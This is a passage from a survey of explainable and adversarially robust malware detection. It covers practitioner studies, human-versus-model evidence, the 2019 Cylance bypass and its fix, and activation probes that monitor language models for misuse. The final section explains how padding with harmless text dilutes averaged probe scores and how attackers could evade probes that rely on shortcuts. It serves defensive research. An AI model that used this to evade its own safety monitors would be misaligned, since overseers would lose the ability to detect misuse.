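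The participants were more tolerant of missed attacks than of false alarms. They explained that customers throw out a detector that raises too many false alarms, whereas every tool misses some attacks and another tool may catch the ones it misses. An attack that evades a detector is a missed attack, and often nobody notices it, so users can be satisfied with a detector that is easy to evade.

Hardening a detector can make it less attractive to buyers. In the five-feature example, capping the weights stopped the attack but caused a false alarm on a harmless app, the kind of error that makes customers switch products.

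Participants didn't consistently find rules easier to understand than learned models. A rule can show exactly what triggered an alert, but large collections of rules written by other people are hard to follow. One manager said that staff who can't make sense of an alert immediately look for whoever wrote the rule.

### How practitioners judge explanations

Mink and colleagues then described four kinds of explanation and asked for reactions.

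| Explanation | Example | Participants who thought it would help | Participants who had met something similar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highlighted features | The file contacts servers known to control malware | 15 | 3 |
| Confidence | The file is malicious with 90% confidence | 14 | 7 |
| Similar examples | The file resembles three known pieces of malware | 16 | 3 |
| Highlighted history | The file appeared in certain earlier attacks | 16 | 4 |

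Most participants were therefore judging something they had never used at work. Ten said that explanations would help them check whether a model was correct, and nine wanted to use them to learn more about an attack. One developer described a process almost identical to the hardening proposal, in which a security expert and a machine-learning expert would examine the important features together, notice that the network had learned something it shouldn't, and look for better features. This was only a possible use, and the study contains no example of someone making such a repair and then testing it against attackers.

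Participants also saw dangers. An engineer worried that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. One manager suggested that analysts could manually investigate every verdict with less than 70% confidence. That policy would miss an attacker who makes the detector confident in a wrong verdict, as the simulated attacker did in one of the MalSets tests.

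The same manager feared that explanations shown to customers could reveal a vendor's intellectual property, and wanted to be able to hide parts of them. Hiding parts would also limit what attackers could learn, since an attacker can become a customer. Nadeem and colleagues criticise security papers for overlooking this problem, because some propose explanations for users and designers that adversaries could also see.

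### When an explanation surprises an expert

Bhusal and colleagues showed specialists real explanations. Their malware specialist compared lists of the top ten features from eight explanation methods for the same PDF detector. The specialist would use only the methods that ranked the average position of images first, followed by the highest and lowest positions. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT met this condition.

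This rule favours explanations that match what the specialist already believes about malicious PDFs. If the detector relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation will look odd, and a specialist who rejects odd explanations may reject the one that reveals the shortcut.

The specialist was more open to a feature on SHAP's list called "author_dot", which they found interesting because they had never considered it a sign of malware. Judging by its name, it counts the dots in the file's author field. The tools that produce malicious PDFs may fill in that field in a distinctive way, or the pattern may be peculiar to this collection of files. In either case, an attacker can write anything in the field, so a designer shouldn't let the verdict depend on it much. The specialist asked to see real files in which the feature had helped. Editing the author field of some malicious files and running the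 detector again would be a more direct check.

A second specialist examined explanations of a detector that looks for unusual sequences of events in system logs. About half the methods gave great importance to an event that records the arrival of a block of data. The specialist said this event shouldn't have been on the list at all, and wanted a confidence level for each method's ranking. Bhusal and colleagues rated the explanations' practical usefulness as low for the logs and low to medium for the PDFs. The ratings rely on one specialist per task, so another might have judged differently.

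### Which evidence people and models use

In *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*, Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023) compared the evidence that people and models use to classify the same files. They built an online game with 20 Windows programs, 11 of them malicious. The players were 72 students and 38 experts from security companies and universities.

Each program came with a report that described the file and what it did in a sandbox. The report had 15 parts, all hidden at first. Players started each round with 20 points and lost one for every part they opened, unless the part was empty. This encouraged them to open the most useful parts first. They had an hour for the whole game.

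On average, experts classified 16.1 of the 20 programs correctly and students classified 13.7. Nobody got all 20 right. Both groups opened about 82 parts in total and mostly preferred the same ones, but experts took 29 minutes on average and students took 44.

The researchers also trained a random forest and a convolutional neural network on 21,944 reports, half of them about malware. They used SHAP to rank the parts of a report by their influence on each model. The models didn't receive the two parts with antivirus information, because the researchers had used that information to label the data. The table shows how some of the other 13 parts ranked, with 1 as the most important.

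| Part of the report | Experts | Random forest | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network traffic | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Processes started or stopped | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| Files read, written or deleted | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Digital signature | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Header information | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Sections of the program | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Resources, such as icons and menus | 13 | 1 | 1 |

The random forest classified 17 of the 20 programs correctly and the neural network 16. Both did about as well as an average expert but relied on different evidence. They ranked the resources first, while the experts opened that part least often. Aonzo and colleagues looked for the reason and found that malware in their data often stored other programs or large blocks of raw data among its resources. It also tended to have odd header entries and section names.

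An attacker can rename a section without affecting the program, but ransomware has to change the victim's files. The experts' preference for behaviour is therefore closer to relying on conserved features. For example, one of the harmless programs in the game, a disk-space viewer, reads a great many files, as ransomware does, but an analyst who opens the list of file operations can see that it writes none. Relying on behaviour isn't a complete protection, because some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects a sandbox. Aonzo and colleagues didn't attack either model, so their study can't show which kind of evidence is harder to fake.

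The two rankings also measure different things. The experts' ranking is based on how often they opened each part, while SHAP estimates how much each part influenced the score. An expert may open the network traffic first, find nothing useful and decide on other grounds. Incomplete data may also explain part of the difference. At least one kind of behaviour was missing from 83% of the training reports, and Aonzo and colleagues suspect this made behaviour less useful to the models.

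In another test, the researchers retrained the models on the five or seven parts that experts used most. They then gave the models only the parts that the five best experts had opened for each program. The experts had correctly classified all 8 programs in the five-part test and all 13 in the seven-part test. The random forest correctly classified 4 of the 8 and 5 of the 13, and the neural network 3 of the 8 and 5 of the 13.

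This test put the models at a disadvantage because they had trained on fuller reports and the researchers filled the gaps with the most common values. On ordinary test data, the models restricted to the seven parts still achieved an AUC of at least 0.95. The low scores therefore show mainly that the models perform poorly when information is missing, and are a poor guide to whether a model could learn from the experts' favourite evidence.

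### Trust in a wrong verdict

Four of the programs came with results from antivirus engines, and two of these results were wrong. The table includes only players who looked at them.

| Program | Engines that flagged it | Experts who classified it correctly | Students who classified it correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | 10 | 29 of 31 | 59 of 64 |
| Harmless | 0 | 27 of 29 | 57 of 63 |
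| Harmless (the disk viewer) | 5 | 23 of 28 | 20 of 61 |
| Malicious, with the engines' results erased | 0 | 28 of 28 | 49 of 61 |

Two thirds of the students agreed with the false alarm. The antivirus results may not have caused all of these mistakes, because the two models also misclassified the disk viewer without those results as input. The bottom row is closer to what happens after a successful evasion, because no engine had flagged the malware. All the experts still recognised it, but a fifth of the students accepted it as harmless.

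Players also judged their own reliability poorly. About half of each group made more mistakes than the number of answers they had called uncertain.

These results concern trust in verdicts, and explanations may have a different effect. In the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, people rated faulty models slightly lower when they saw explanations. Neither the interviews nor the game tested whether an explanation makes a wrong malware verdict more convincing. To test this, researchers would have to show some analysts the verdict alone and others the verdict with an explanation, then compare their mistakes.

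### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a list of attributions into a readable paragraph, but the paragraph may be no more accurate than the list. In *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation*, Gravereaux and Islam (2025) used a boosted-tree detector with EMBER's features. They calculated SHAP values for each file and added them up by feature group. They then trained TinyLlama, a small language model, on 1,000 files to explain the detector's verdict from the five most important groups, and tested it on 50.

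They scored each explanation by comparing it with a reference text based on the same SHAP values. On scales where 1 is a perfect match, the best version averaged 0.754 for similarity of meaning but only 0.017 for BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share. A low BLEU score may just mean that the model used different words, so it isn't strong evidence of a bad explanation. But neither measure shows whether the explanation is faithful to the detector, because any error in the SHAP values would also be in the reference text.

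Gravereaux and Islam conclude that such explanations increase analysts' confidence, but no analysts took part in the study. More confidence would also be harmful whenever the verdict or explanation is wrong. One sample explanation mentions two sections with "high entropy, indicating secrecy" in a file that the detector rated as almost certainly harmless. Ordinary compression also produces high entropy, so an analyst could easily read too much into that phrase.

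An alternative is to compare the explanation with independent information about the file. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, propose translating the most important features into known malware techniques. If M is the set of techniques that the explanation points to and R is the set recorded for the file, their consistency score is

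C = 2|M ∩ R| / (|M| + |R|)

If an explanation points to three techniques, the record lists four, and two appear in both, the score is 4/7, or about 0.57. If none of the important features corresponds to any behaviour, the system reports that it can't interpret the explanation. The string "QQSV", which separated unpacked from packed files in the planted-fault experiment, would probably produce this result. The score could alert a designer to some shortcuts, although many legitimate features also have no behavioural meaning.

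Alharbi and Syed state that a high score shows only that an explanation is plausible. A detector could rely on a shortcut while an unfaithful explanation lists sensible techniques. They plan to test whether the score separates correct verdicts from wrong ones, but the plan excludes attackers who manipulate the detector or the explanation.

### Attack and repair in a commercial antivirus

Few vendors let outsiders study their detectors, so there are few public cases in which understanding a detector led to its repair. One well-documented case began with an attack on CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that uses a neural network to classify Windows programs. In July 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!* Its researchers had studied the model inside the product and found that it treated content from certain legitimate software as far too strong a sign that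 a program was harmless. When they added such content to malware, the product usually classified the result as harmless, and the malware still worked.

The researchers worked from the product's own code and data and didn't need an explanation method such as SHAP. Vendors can't rely on secrecy to prevent this, because attackers can often study the models that security products install on customers' computers, as TrustedSec's *The Defensive Stack Is Exposed* also points out.

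The researchers and Cylance disagreed about how well the attack worked. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes the researchers' success rates of 100% for ten common kinds of malware and close to 90% for a larger sample of 384. Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, confirmed the flaw but said it wasn't universal and affected only one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances.

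Even the lower figure would be serious, since an attacker whose file is caught can try another. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice about the flaw, warned that even unsophisticated attackers could exploit it. Some of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed believed that evading a learned model takes more expertise than evading rules. Although this flaw took expertise to find, attackers could then exploit it with almost none.

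Cylance learned of the flaw on the day the researchers published it and began distributing a fix three days later. The company described three changes:

- The software that reads each file now looks for signs of manipulated features and stops them from affecting the score.
- The model now detects when certain features have a disproportionate weight.
- The features that were easiest to tamper with are gone.

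The second change has the same aim as Sec-SVM's limits on weights. The third is a direct repair, but it fails if attackers can find substitutes for the deleted features. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to block the specific content the researchers had used and to make similar attacks more difficult, but wrote that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering".

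That judgement came from research on other subjects, such as image recognition, not from a test of the repaired product. The CERT Coordination Center knew of no public evidence about whether program files were as easy to manipulate. Later experiments have shown that attackers can evade many Windows detectors, which supports the concern in general but doesn't establish whether it applies to this product.

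Outsiders had trouble even finding out whether the original attack still worked. In September 2019, seven weeks after the fix, Skylight Cyber reported that the home edition was still vulnerable and that Skylight had been unable to check the business edition. Cylance had told the CERT Coordination Center that it had fully fixed the flaw.

In this case, understanding the model led first to an attack and within days to a repair. Testing the repair would require an adaptive attack by someone who knew about all three changes, and the evidence does not include one. The case became public because the original attack succeeded. Vendors may find and repair similar weaknesses privately, or look for them and miss them, but neither outcome appears in the public record.

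Buyers can't easily make up for this by trying a product themselves. Ponte and colleagues attacked their 30 detectors and also tested them on files collected five years after the training data. Most of the neural networks did well only on files from the same period as their training data. A customer who tested such a detector for a month after its release would see its best performance, and would learn nothing about how well it resists evasion without attacking it.

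### Detectors that read a language model's activity

Companies that offer language models also need to recognise malicious inputs, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. One approach uses an interpretability technique as the detector itself. As a language model reads and writes, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. In its simplest form, it calculates

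sₜ = σ(v · hₜ + b)

where hₜ is the layer's activity at token t, v is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. Developers train v and b on labelled examples and leave the language model unchanged.

TCAV trains the same kind of linear classifier to find its concept activation vector. An analyst using TCAV tests whether the network's answer depends on the concept, while a monitor uses the classifier directly to flag conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes how probes moved from the first purpose, finding out what information a simple classifier could extract from a model's activity, to the second. According to the paper, later studies showed that probes can reliably detect high-stakes conversations and hidden deceptive intent, often earlier and with less computation than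 classifiers that read the text. Probes need less computation because they reuse numbers that the language model has already calculated, instead of running a second language model over the whole text. The paper notes that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed low-computation classifiers against misuse on this basis in 2025.

A monitor also has to combine the scores for individual tokens into a verdict on the conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* lists several refinements, including attention, which learns how much each token should count, and an exponential moving average:

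mₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁

This average gives the most weight to recent tokens. Suppose a conversation contains ten consecutive harmful tokens that each score 1 and 1,000 harmless ones that each score 0. The plain average is about 0.01, so an attacker could hide the harmful part by adding more harmless text, much as the attack on Cylance added harmless content to malware. With α = 0.1, the moving average reaches 0.65 by the end of the harmful part. A monitor that flags any conversation in which the moving average exceeds 0.5 would flag this one, even if the attacker added harmless text afterwards.

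This monitor has the same guarantee as a monotone classifier when text is added at the end, because a typical language model processes text from left to right and later text doesn't change its activity on earlier text. The guarantee doesn't cover text added elsewhere. If nine harmless tokens separated each harmful token from the next, the moving average would never exceed about 0.15.

Reading the language model's activity instead of the text might itself make evasion harder. An attacker can disguise a request with unusual wording or a code, but the model still has to work out its meaning to help. If the probe detects that meaning, it may be relying on something close to a conserved feature. A high detection rate on ordinary examples isn't enough to confirm this hypothesis about what the probe has learned.

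A probe can also learn a shortcut. If most of the harmful training examples are about computer networks, for instance, it may learn to recognise that topic instead of harm. Or it may extract information from the language model's activity that the model doesn't use. In either case, an attacker might find wording that lowers the probe's score without making the model's answer less useful. Designers would have to test for this with attackers who know about the probe and try to lower its score while still getting harmful help from the model.

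In its notice about Cylance, the CERT Coordination Center told developers of security products to keep using signatures, rules and other traditional methods alongside machine learning. The same precaution makes sense for probes, because an attacker who evades a probe would still face other checks.
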